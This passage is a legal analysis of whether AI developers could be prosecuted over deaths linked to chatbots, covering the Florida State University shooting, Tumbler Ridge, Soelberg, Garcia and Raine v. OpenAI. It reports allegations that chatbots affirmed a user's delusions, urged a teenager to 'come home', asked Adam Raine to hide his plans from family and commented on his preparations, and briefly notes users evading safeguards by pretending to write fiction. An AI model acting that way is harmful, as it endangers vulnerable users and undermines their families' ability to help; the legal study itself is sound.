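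FedEx delivered sealed parcels and Twitter displayed what its users wrote, but ChatGPT generated a new answer to each of Ikner's questions, which is closer to the individual help that Backpage's staff gave. Backpage's staff, however, were people who knew what the advertisements were for. Most people use ChatGPT for legitimate purposes, and nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI designed it to attract murderers. An aiding and abetting charge would become realistic if staff had deliberately switched off safeguards to keep violent users as customers.

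### When another person's crime does not break the chain

A charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence would be based on OpenAI's own decisions about ChatGPT, so the prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted Ikner to kill. In other states, the Model Penal Code's rule on suicide would not apply because the user killed someone else. But the developer would argue that the killer's deliberate crime was an intervening act.

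The convictions of James and Jennifer Crumbley show that this defence can fail. In November 2021, their 15-year-old son killed four students at Oxford High School in Michigan. James had bought him the gun four days earlier, and Jennifer had taken him to practise with it. On the morning of the shooting, a teacher found his drawing of a gun and a bleeding person, with a written plea for help. The school called in his parents, but they did not mention the gun, check whether he had it or take him home. Separate juries convicted them of involuntary manslaughter in 2024, and each received 10 to 15 years in prison.

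Their son had already pleaded guilty to murder, so nobody doubted that he was responsible for the killings. Before the parents' trials, the Michigan Court of Appeals had held that an intentional crime ordinarily breaks the chain of causation, but that this one might not, because a jury could find that the parents should reasonably have foreseen it. The court stressed how unusual the facts were.

The Crumbleys knew the killer well, had given him the weapon and could have stopped him that morning by taking him home. As parents, they also had a legal duty to control a child who was a danger to others. A developer has no such duty to control an adult user. In the Florida State University case, investigators say Ikner used his stepmother's former service weapon, so OpenAI did not supply the gun (Schneider (2026), in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*).

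OpenAI says it could not have known what Ikner planned. If that means no employee knew, it is a good defence to a charge that requires actual knowledge, but a weaker one to the claim that a reasonable developer would have built software to recognise such a sequence of questions. To win on that claim in Florida, the prosecutor would probably need a document, such as a test report, showing that ChatGPT missed obvious preparations for an attack.

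Factual causation could be easier to prove in a mass shooting than in a suicide, because the prosecutor has to show only that the particular victims would otherwise have lived. If ChatGPT's answer about the student union changed when or where the gunman attacked, the two men he killed might have survived without it, even if he would have killed somebody else. But the prosecutor would have to prove that the gunman relied on the answer, and a student at the university could probably have guessed that a building with places to eat would be busy around lunchtime.

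English courts would be less receptive to a negligence charge. A sane adult's decision to commit murder is at least as free as the decision to take heroin in *Kennedy*, and it would normally break the chain of causation even if the developer should have foreseen it. The result might be different if the killer was too mentally ill to be fully responsible for the killing.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

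In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate alleges that over months of conversations ChatGPT told him that his mother was watching him and that he could trust nobody except ChatGPT, and agreed that she and a friend had tried to poison him. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that OpenAI did not address these allegations directly, but said it was improving ChatGPT's training to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

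An aiding and abetting charge would almost certainly fail. The publicly available conversations do not mention killing anyone, so even a person who had typed ChatGPT's replies might not have known a murder was coming. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full conversation history. A criminal investigator could obtain it with a warrant, and it might change this conclusion.

Negligence fits the allegations much better. According to the estate, OpenAI cut months of safety testing for GPT-4o to one week to launch before Google, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overrode safety objections. If this is true, the case would resemble the rushed launch, except that the chief executive would have known about the objections. A prosecutor would still need to show that the objections concerned users with delusions, or at least a danger to life, and not merely a need for more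 time to test the model's coding.

Soelberg's illness would make legal causation easier to prove but factual causation harder, as when a user in psychosis dies by suicide. The estate itself says he was already mentally unstable when he encountered GPT-4o, so he might have come to suspect his mother anyway. The most useful evidence would be a transcript in which ChatGPT suggested she was dangerous before he did. Connecticut prosecutors could then consider criminally negligent homicide, which is only a misdemeanour in that state.

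### Tumbler Ridge and the suspended account

The Tumbler Ridge case has the best public evidence that a developer's staff knew about a dangerous user. OpenAI's systems flagged the future shooter's account, and the company suspended it in June 2025. Some employees were worried enough to consider telling the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Michigan Public. OpenAI decided the messages did not meet its threshold for reporting, which required an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. The user opened a second account without being detected. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people and then died.

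OpenAI has since said it is strengthening its rules for referring accounts to the police. British Columbia alleges in its civil suit that one telephone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

Suspending the account is strong evidence against aiding and abetting. Canada's Criminal Code requires a helper to act for the purpose of aiding the crime, and a company that wanted the user to succeed would be unlikely to suspend the account. Criminal negligence is more plausible. The question of whether to call the police reached the company's leaders, so a prosecutor might not find it hard to identify a responsible senior officer.

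The main difficulty is that failing to call the police is an omission, so a prosecutor would have to find a legal duty to act. The Criminal Code imposes a duty on anyone who undertakes to do something if failing to do it could endanger life. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI undertook to report dangerous users when it adopted a policy for doing so. But in *R v Browne* (1997), Ontario's Court of Appeal acquitted a man who had told his dying girlfriend that he would take her to hospital and then called a taxi instead of an ambulance. The court required a binding commitment that someone could reasonably rely on. OpenAI's internal policy was a weaker commitment than the man's promise, because nobody in Tumbler Ridge was relying on it.

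Causation would also be difficult to prove. The prosecutor would have to show what the police would have done in June 2025, and that their response would still have prevented an attack the following February. They might have visited the user, found no evidence of a plan and left. A charge based on the second account would avoid the problem of omission, because OpenAI was again providing a service to someone it had judged too dangerous to keep as a user. But that charge would fail unless the later conversations contributed to the attack.

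### Whether a developer has a duty to warn

The usual starting point in American law is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police questioned and released him, nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims and 17 that only permit them to do so.

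Lior argues that courts should recognise a narrow version of this duty for AI companies. Therapists have to break a patient's confidence to warn a victim, but users of general-purpose chatbots have much weaker rights to confidentiality. Developers also already flag dangerous conversations. Lior cites a civil suit against Google over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas, in which his father alleges that the company's systems flagged Jonathan's Gemini account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Google says Gemini referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times.

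There are good reasons to keep any duty narrow. Even trained therapists are bad at predicting violence, and a reviewer who has read a few messages knows far less. A broad duty would produce many false reports about people who were writing fiction or venting anger. Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, asks how far people want AI tools to watch them and guess whether they are planning crimes (Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026)). Lior accepts that a broad duty could discourage companies from monitoring conversations, but expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse.

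The lack of a named victim is another obstacle. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young man threatened to kill an unnamed child in a neighbourhood and then did so. The Californian court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to that threat. The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Palmer v Tees Health Authority* (1999), after a psychiatric patient killed a four-year-old girl. Ikner's messages mentioned a place but no individual. Soelberg's conversations often concerned his mother, but the public ones contain no threat to kill her.

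*Tarasoff* is also a civil rule, and breaching it ordinarily leads to damages. A criminal court could use it to find the legal duty required for liability for an omission, but if a court first did so in a homicide case, the company would have had little notice that silence was a crime. The 21 prosecutors who wrote to AI companies in December 2026 asked them to refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams. They also complained that OpenAI had no mandatory policy for alerting the police, according to the Associated Press. They presented referral as a safeguard that companies should adopt, and their request would have been stronger if they could have cited an existing legal duty.

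The best rule would cover only threats that a human reviewer has read and found credible, specific and serious. The Tumbler Ridge case might not meet that test, since OpenAI says it saw no immediate risk. A legislature could require companies to report threats at a lower threshold and set an ordinary penalty for failing to do so. Prosecutors would then not have to prove that the failure to report caused a death.

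### Florida's proposal for a new offence

On 8 September 2026, Uthmeier proposed a law that would let prosecutors seek criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. It would cover any business that owns, controls or distributes the system, including any with practical control over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. The penalties could include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring (The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026)). The state could also suspend a company's activity in Florida, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Legislators are unlikely to consider the proposal before their regular session begins in March 2027.

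Uthmeier's office did not publish the full text or explain what a company would have to know or intend. That explanation matters because Uthmeier promised criminal sanctions for companies "when their chatbots break the law", and a chatbot has no guilty mind. Legislators would have to decide what to require instead.

If the law dropped the mental-state requirement and put nothing in its place, a company would be guilty whenever its chatbot's answer helped someone commit a crime. Suppose a user asks when a shopping centre is busiest, gets a correct answer and attacks it the next day, without ever mentioning violence to the chatbot. The developer would be guilty even though no reasonable safeguard could have caught the question. Dropping the requirement would therefore remove the mental-state problem only by punishing companies without fault. It would be particularly unfair to a distributor,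 such as a shop that uses another company's model to answer customers and cannot change how it was trained.

Sheppard suggests prosecuting "the functional equivalent of a guilty mens rea" (the legal term for a guilty mind). A court would ask whether the chatbot had enough information to make the crime highly foreseeable, and helped anyway. The shopping centre question would not meet this test, but Ikner's sequence of questions might. The test assesses the conversation better, but it still does not assess the company. A developer that had tested its model thoroughly would be guilty if its safeguards failed once in a billion conversations.

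Supporters could reply that respondeat superior already makes American companies guilty of crimes that their employees commit against orders. The comparison has some force, since a developer controls its chatbot more completely than an employer controls its staff. But under respondeat superior, at least one employee has chosen to do wrong. When none has, making the company compensate the victims is reasonable, but convicting it of a serious crime is much harder to justify.

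Florida could instead copy the structure of the UK's Bribery Act 2010. Under section 7, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to benefit it, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Under a similar law on chatbots, a company would be guilty if its model gave foreseeable help with a serious crime, unless the company proved that its safeguards were reasonable. Prosecutors would not need to find an employee who intended the crime. The reference to control over safety settings suggests that Uthmeier's office may have considered this kind of fault, but only the text of a bill could confirm whether it did.

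No version of the law could apply to the Florida State University shooting, because the US Constitution prohibits retroactive criminal laws. If Uthmeier charges OpenAI over those deaths, he will have to rely on the law as it stood in April 2025.

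## Speech, immunity and other legal barriers to a prosecution

If Florida charged OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, the company's lawyers would probably ask a judge to dismiss the case before a jury heard any evidence. Their two strongest arguments would be that the charge punishes speech and that a federal statute protects online services from this kind of liability. Both arguments would be much weaker against a British prosecutor, who would nevertheless find it harder to get the company's documents.

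### The free speech motion and *Garcia*

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech. If a law punishes speech because of its content, the government usually must show that the law is narrowly written to serve a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. The First Amendment does not protect some kinds of speech, including fraud, incitement to imminent lawless action, and speech integral to a crime, such as a robber's demand for money.

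A developer would argue that its chatbot's replies are protected speech, as Character Technologies did in *Garcia*. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, a think tank commentary, quotes the company's claim that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product liability suits over speech blamed for a suicide or homicide.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) sets out the allegations of Sewell Setzer's mother, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage. Setzer started using Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*. He came to believe he was in love with one of them, withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 he asked the character what it would think if he could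 "come home" right then. The chatbot urged him to, and he died soon afterwards. Character Technologies said it cared deeply about its users' safety, according to the Free Speech Center.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller defend the rights of young men it could not legally serve. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". In her view, the company had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining how it resembled them. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to a language model.

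Conway therefore left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. She let the product liability claims proceed over defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not over the ideas its characters expressed.

No higher court reviewed the ruling, and as the decision of one trial judge it does not bind other courts. Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early (Rinkerman, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, 2026). In January 2026 they agreed "in principle" to settle this case and several other families' cases (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

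Goldman, a law professor, argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge was plainly wrong to doubt that chatbot output is speech, because stringing words together is speech. Goldman thinks the harder question is who is speaking. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also argues that AI output is speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a warning that if it is not treated as speech, governments could restrict what chatbots tell users about gender or marriage. These critics are probably right that courts should treat chatbot output as speech, but that would not settle a criminal case, because people can commit crimes by speaking.

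Chatbot output can be treated as speech and still create liability, as a July 2026 ruling shows. A Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false accusations that its chatbot allegedly made about him. She applied ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A civil suit over the Florida State University shooting raises the constitutional free speech issue more directly. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of one of the men killed has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

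### Encouraging and assisting suicide in Minnesota

The Minnesota Supreme Court's *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) is the best guide to how the First Amendment applies to speech about suicide. William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse, had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to end their lives. Two of them, a man in England and a student in Canada, died. Minnesota convicted him under a law against intentionally advising, encouraging or assisting suicide, which carried up to 15 years in prison or a $30,000 fine.

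The court held that the state could prosecute him for assisting suicide but not for advising or encouraging it. Prosecutors had argued that his words were integral to a crime, but suicide was not a crime in Minnesota. The incitement exception did not apply either, because it covers only encouragement of unlawful acts. The ban on encouragement was also too broad to survive strict scrutiny, because it could apply to someone who supported a relative's decision to die.

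The court upheld the ban on assistance because it covered only help directly connected to a suicide. It said words alone could be assistance if they gave someone what they needed to carry out the act, as instructions might. A dissenting judge thought the state could not punish even assistance if it consisted entirely of speech, according to Verdict's *Minnesota Court Rules First Amendment Protects Encouraging Suicide* (2014). Melchert-Dinkel was later convicted again, for assisting the man's suicide. In *FEN v. State* (2016), the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the conviction of an organisation, the right-to-die group Final Exit Network, for the same offence.

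A chatbot's encouragement may help prove causation by showing that the user's decision was not free, but under the Minnesota decisions the First Amendment is more likely to protect encouragement than practical instructions. Those decisions do not bind other states, but a developer charged under section 401 of California's Penal Code would use *Melchert-Dinkel* to challenge the words "advises" and "encourages" in that section.

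A manslaughter charge avoids part of this problem, because causing another person's death is a crime even where suicide is not. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, the highest court in Massachusetts held that the First Amendment did not protect Michelle Carter's words, because they were integral to involuntary manslaughter. A prosecutor would cite that decision, but Carter knew the person she was pressuring to kill himself, while a developer's staff usually know nothing about the user.

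### Charging careless design instead of words

A prosecutor could best answer the free speech motion by arguing that the crime was releasing and running a badly tested product. Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia* between the app's defects and its characters' ideas. Goldman calls this distinction illusory, arguing that design choices are expressive and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does.

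This objection has more force when a prosecutor says the chatbot should have been less sympathetic, which is plainly an attack on its replies, than when the prosecutor says the company ignored 200 alerts about a suicidal user. The second allegation is mostly about the company's staffing and procedures, although the jury would still have to read the conversations to decide whether the failure caused the death.

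The First Amendment could also raise the level of fault a prosecutor must prove. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a state cannot convict someone of making threats unless they were at least reckless about whether others would take their words as threats. A developer would argue that criminal negligence is likewise too low a standard for a homicide charge based on speech. The argument would matter more in California than in Florida, which already requires something close to recklessness.

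When a user kills someone else, First Amendment protection depends largely on what the chatbot provided. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI has not conceded any such intent, and the First Amendment would ordinarily protect a factual answer about when a student union is busy.

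A judge would probably not dismiss a well-drafted negligence charge on free speech grounds, but might stop the prosecutor from treating the content of the chatbot's replies as the wrongdoing. A charge of encouraging suicide would be at much greater risk of dismissal.

### Section 230 and text that nobody else wrote

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prohibits treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a libel on a social network, for example, the victim can usually sue the user but not the network. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

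A developer could claim immunity under Section 230 by arguing that its model learned from other people's writing and only responds to what users type. The prosecutor would answer that nobody else wrote the model's reply, so the developer was at least partly responsible for creating it. According to Rinkerman, the complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI*, a civil suit over the Florida State University shooting, makes the same argument as the prosecutor would, before OpenAI has raised the defence. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not protect generative AI.

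The prosecutor's reading is much closer to the statute. The defence would be stronger if a chatbot had simply quoted a web page, or if another user had written the harmful part of a character's instructions. The defence still works well for services that distribute other people's products. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge relied on Section 230 to dismiss a case about fraudulent apps in Google's store, though the plaintiffs could try again.

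A developer that invokes both Section 230 and the First Amendment may also weaken its own case. Its free speech claim is strongest if the chatbot's replies are the company's own expression, but those replies are then hard to describe as information provided by another party, which is what Section 230 covers. Goldman suggests that the defendants in *Garcia* may have relied on users' right to receive speech partly to avoid saying who was speaking.

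Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, but this exemption is of limited use to prosecutors because Congress has not passed a general homicide law. The federal manslaughter statute mainly covers deaths in places under federal control, such as military bases and ships at sea, so states would have to prosecute most deaths linked to chatbots.

States can enforce their criminal laws only if these are consistent with Section 230. In 2016 California charged Backpage's chief executive and two of its owners with pimping offences over advertisements on the site. A judge dismissed the charges because Section 230 protected the publication of other people's advertisements. When the state filed new charges, another judge dismissed the pimping charges but let money laundering charges continue. In 2018 Congress created an exception for some state prosecutions over sex trafficking and prostitution,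 but not for homicide. If a court treated a chatbot's reply as another person's information, Section 230 could defeat a state homicide charge based on that reply.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court decided in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a judge's refusal of Section 230 protection. The judges treated the law as a defence against liability, not as immunity from being sued (Masnick and Beadon, *Section 230*). *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) criticises the decision because it forces companies through long and expensive cases before they can appeal. State criminal courts have their own rules on early appeals, but a developer can no longer assume that Section 230 will keep it out of a trial.

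### Whether federal law overrides a state prosecution

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, conflicting state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law that would stop a state from prosecuting an AI company for homicide.

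Rinkerman reports that OpenAI moved Florida's civil suit to federal court, arguing partly that federal law pre-empted, or overrode, the state's consumer-protection claims. Florida called the argument "risible". A federal judge returned the case to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). OpenAI may still be able to raise pre-emption there, because a decision about which court should hear a case does not necessarily settle that defence.

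The argument would be weaker against a manslaughter charge. States have always had the main responsibility for punishing homicide, and their manslaughter laws apply to everyone. In *People v. Chicago Magnet Wire* (1989), the Illinois Supreme Court let prosecutors charge a company and its managers with crimes over injuries to workers, even though federal law regulated workplace safety. A federal law on AI testing would probably not prevent a homicide prosecution either, unless Congress clearly said that it did. The offence Uthmeier proposed for AI companies would be more vulnerable, because it would single out the industry that Congress might regulate.

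### Whether the company had fair notice

A defendant can also argue that it had no way of knowing its conduct was criminal. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), South Carolina's courts had convicted Black protesters of trespass for refusing to leave a lunch counter, under a law against entering property without permission. The US Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the protesters could not have foreseen that the courts would apply the law to refusing to leave.

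The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Lanier* (1997) that fair notice does not require an earlier case with the same facts. A developer would still point out that no court has convicted an AI company of homicide, and might cite Uthmeier's proposal as a sign that even Florida's attorney general thought the law needed changing. But manslaughter laws have long applied to new technologies, and a company does not need a chatbot precedent to know it should not ignore repeated evidence that its product is endangering lives.

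European human rights law has a similar rule. In *R v Misra*, two doctors argued that gross negligence manslaughter was too vague to satisfy it, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. A fair notice motion against an ordinary negligence charge would therefore probably fail in either country. The motion would be much more likely to succeed if the prosecution depended on a new legal duty to report users to the police, or on treating the contents of monitoring software as the company's knowledge.

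### How these defences change outside the United States

A developer prosecuted in England could rely on the right to free expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but Article 10 expressly allows proportionate restrictions to protect health and other people's rights. Parliament has made it a crime to intentionally encourage suicide, and English courts would be much less likely than Minnesota's to strike down that law.

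Britain also has no equivalent of Section 230's broad protection. Its hosting rules can prevent criminal liability for information "provided by a recipient of the service", but normally only if the host does not know about the unlawful content or removes it quickly after learning of it. A court would find it hard to treat a chatbot's own reply as information provided by the user. Federal pre-emption does not arise either, because Parliament passed the 2007 Act for the whole of the UK.

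### Getting evidence and collecting a fine abroad

Section 28 of the 2007 Act gives British courts jurisdiction over a death in Britain but does not give British police access to files in San Francisco. In *R (KBR) v Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that British investigators could not use their usual power to demand documents held abroad from an American company with no business of its own in the UK, because Parliament had not clearly extended the power that far.

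A 2019 agreement between Britain and the United States, in force since 2022, lets British authorities obtain some records faster by ordering American service providers directly to hand over users' data. This could include a dead user's conversations. But the agreement covers only offences punishable by at least three years in prison, and the penalty for corporate manslaughter is a fine. To use it, investigators would probably have to be investigating an individual for gross negligence manslaughter as well. The agreement also applies to data that a provider holds for its users, so it would not normally cover safety tests or emails between executives.

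To obtain some evidence from an American developer, British prosecutors would need help from the American government, which can refuse a request that conflicts with important public policy. The First Amendment could therefore affect a British prosecution indirectly, particularly if the charge were encouraging suicide. A Chinese developer would be harder to investigate, because Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

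If a foreign company ignores the proceedings, an English court can enter a plea of not guilty on its behalf and try it in its absence. But prosecutors would find it difficult to convict the company without its internal documents. American courts would not normally collect the fine, so the authorities would have to look for assets in Britain. They could pursue the defendant's own bank accounts there, but not automatically those of a British subsidiary, which is a separate company.

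Florida prosecutors have an easier task against OpenAI because they can ask California courts to help obtain witnesses and documents. They would still face delays and disputes over what the company must disclose.

### What a user agreement can and cannot do

A developer's terms of use may forbid users to discuss self-harm or plan violence, require children to have a parent's permission, and limit the company's liability. These terms do not prevent a prosecution, because the state brings the criminal case and never agreed to them. For the same reason, a clause sending disputes to private arbitration does not bind the prosecutor. Even in a civil case, English consumer law prevents a business from excluding liability for a death caused by its negligence.

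A user's own breach of the rules does not excuse the company either. In *R v Wacker* (2002), a lorry driver was convicted of manslaughter after 58 people he was smuggling into Britain suffocated in his container. He argued that he owed them no duty of care because they had joined in the illegal plan. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument, holding that their participation might defeat a civil claim but did not prevent a manslaughter conviction.

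Terms of use can still be evidence about fault. A clear warning, backed by safeguards that work, would help show that the company took reasonable care. But a ban on discussing self-harm could help the prosecutor by showing that the company expected some users to discuss it. If the company's software recorded hundreds of breaches and nobody acted, a jury might conclude that the rule existed mainly to protect the company in court.

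The user's breach could also affect causation. If an adult spent hours defeating a chatbot's safeguards with a technique no tester had seen before, the company could plausibly argue that even a careful developer would not have prevented the death. The argument would be much weaker if a teenager got the same answer by claiming to be writing a story, especially if the company already knew that this worked.

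## A worked charging decision on the facts alleged in Raine v. OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a useful case for applying these rules together because the family has published long extracts from the conversations and OpenAI has formally answered the allegations. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed their *Complaint* (2025) that August and later expanded it in a *First Amended Complaint*. They are suing three OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over Adam's death.

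### The allegations and OpenAI's answers

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. According to the Raines, by late autumn he was confiding in it about loneliness and bereavement, and in December he mentioned thoughts of suicide. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. The Raines allege that ChatGPT answered his questions about suicide methods, and that between 22 March and 4 April he told it about four attempts. On 27 March he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to, and suggested making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". It allegedly offered to help with a suicide note and, a few hours before he died, gave him practical feedback on his preparations.

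OpenAI's lawyers replied on 25 November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death and that the full conversations show this. ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the original complaint quoted selected passages that need more context, and that it gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family has since chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

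Both accounts of the referrals could be accurate. The Raines themselves say that ChatGPT suggested Adam seek help and then continued the conversation, so the dispute is mostly about what it wrote next.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages in these conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16. Yet the software gave his last photograph a self-harm risk score of zero, and OpenAI never cut off a conversation. Besides pointing to the referrals, OpenAI says that Adam tried to get around its safeguards, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. A prosecutor would want OpenAI's logs to confirm that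 the software produced these scores at the time and to find out whether any employee saw them.

The Raines allege that OpenAI spent a single week on safety tests before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted longer. Suzanne Adams's estate makes much the same allegation. Altman has defended the company's approach in general terms, telling an audience on the day Adam died that a company learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low".

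The Raines give equal weight to changes in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Earlier guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the Raines describe. From May 2024, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to encourage distressed users to seek support, to offer crisis resources where applicable, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of prohibited content to a section about taking care in risky situations, although ChatGPT still had to avoid encouraging or enabling it. A member of the company's safety team had told the New York Times that users find it jarring when a chatbot cuts them off, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

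Finally, OpenAI blames other causes. Futurism quotes OpenAI's argument that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, and reports that the company accused him of breaking its terms of service. OpenAI also points to other people's failure to respond to his distress, and to risk factors that, by his own account, began several years before he used ChatGPT. The family's own complaint supports the last point, because it quotes a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since about age 11.

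No court appears to have ruled on any of these questions. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists the suit among the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which were still pending when the court coordinated them that year.

### Corporate manslaughter, if Adam had died in England

Suppose Adam had lived and died in Leeds, OpenAI had made the same decisions in San Francisco, and a prosecutor could prove the specific events the Raines describe. The prosecutor would still have to prove the family's conclusions, such as that ChatGPT caused the death, and the jury would also hear about the referrals and Adam's history. The charge would have to be corporate manslaughter, because section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 came into force more than a year after he died.

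Jurisdiction would be simple, since Adam suffered the fatal harm in England, but choosing the defendant would take more work. The Raines sue a non-profit parent that published the Model Spec, a subsidiary that developed ChatGPT and ran Adam's paid subscription, and another subsidiary that owned the technology. The company that ran the service is the natural defendant. The prosecutor would need employment and board records to find out whether the people who shortened the tests and changed the rules were working for that company or its parent, so that a jury could be sure it had the right organisation.

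The judge would probably find that OpenAI owed Adam a duty to take reasonable care in designing and running the chatbot, especially because he was a paying customer and the company's software had stored his age. The prosecutor would not need to establish a broader duty to prevent his suicide.

To prove a gross breach, the prosecutor should concentrate on how OpenAI ran ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, not on the launch 11 months earlier. The tests before launch were shortened, but the team that reportedly called the process "squeezed" was responsible for catastrophic risks, and more time might not have led it to test conversations with suicidal teenagers. GPT-4o had also scored 100 per cent on a test of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions. The Raines infer from a later OpenAI report that this test used single questions, and that the score fell to 73.5 per cent in longer exchanges.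 The perfect score would help any manager who relied on it, but it would also help the prosecutor argue that OpenAI had tested a product designed for long conversations by asking it one question at a time.

By late March, the evidence of danger was much more specific. Adam had described several attempts, and the software was flagging his messages every week. A jury could decide that any reasonable company would have had a way to get such an account to a human reviewer. Twenty-three high-confidence warnings about one child are very different from millions of doubtful alerts spread across many users. The Raines argue that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT refuse here too, because it reliably refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. The comparison is only partly fair, because recognising a request for a book is easier than judging whether a distressed teenager is safer if the conversation ends.

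OpenAI's best defence would be that its policy of continuing to talk to users who mentioned suicide was reasonable. That justifies continuing to talk to Adam, but not asking him to hide evidence from his family or commenting on his preparations, conduct that the company's own rules appear to have prohibited. The prosecutor would therefore need to show how little OpenAI did to check that ChatGPT followed those rules.

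The most important missing evidence is evidence of what OpenAI knew about similar conversations before April 2025. The Raines allege that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises among users, but only "on information and belief", meaning without claiming first-hand knowledge. If the data exist and managers did nothing, a jury could be sure of a gross breach. Otherwise, the flags and transcripts might still be enough, but the defence would have a reasonable chance.

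The role of senior management would be easier to prove. The Model Spec applied to the whole product, and OpenAI changed its rules on self-harm twice in nine months, so the company could not easily describe the problem as one bad decision. The prosecutor would still need to know who approved those changes and who decided how flagged messages were handled. If senior managers did both, a jury could be sure that they played a substantial part in the breach.

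Causation is much harder. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to take particular care when a defendant failed to protect someone from self-harm. If the failures continued over a period, prosecutors have to identify when the breach became gross and whether action from then on would have prevented the death.

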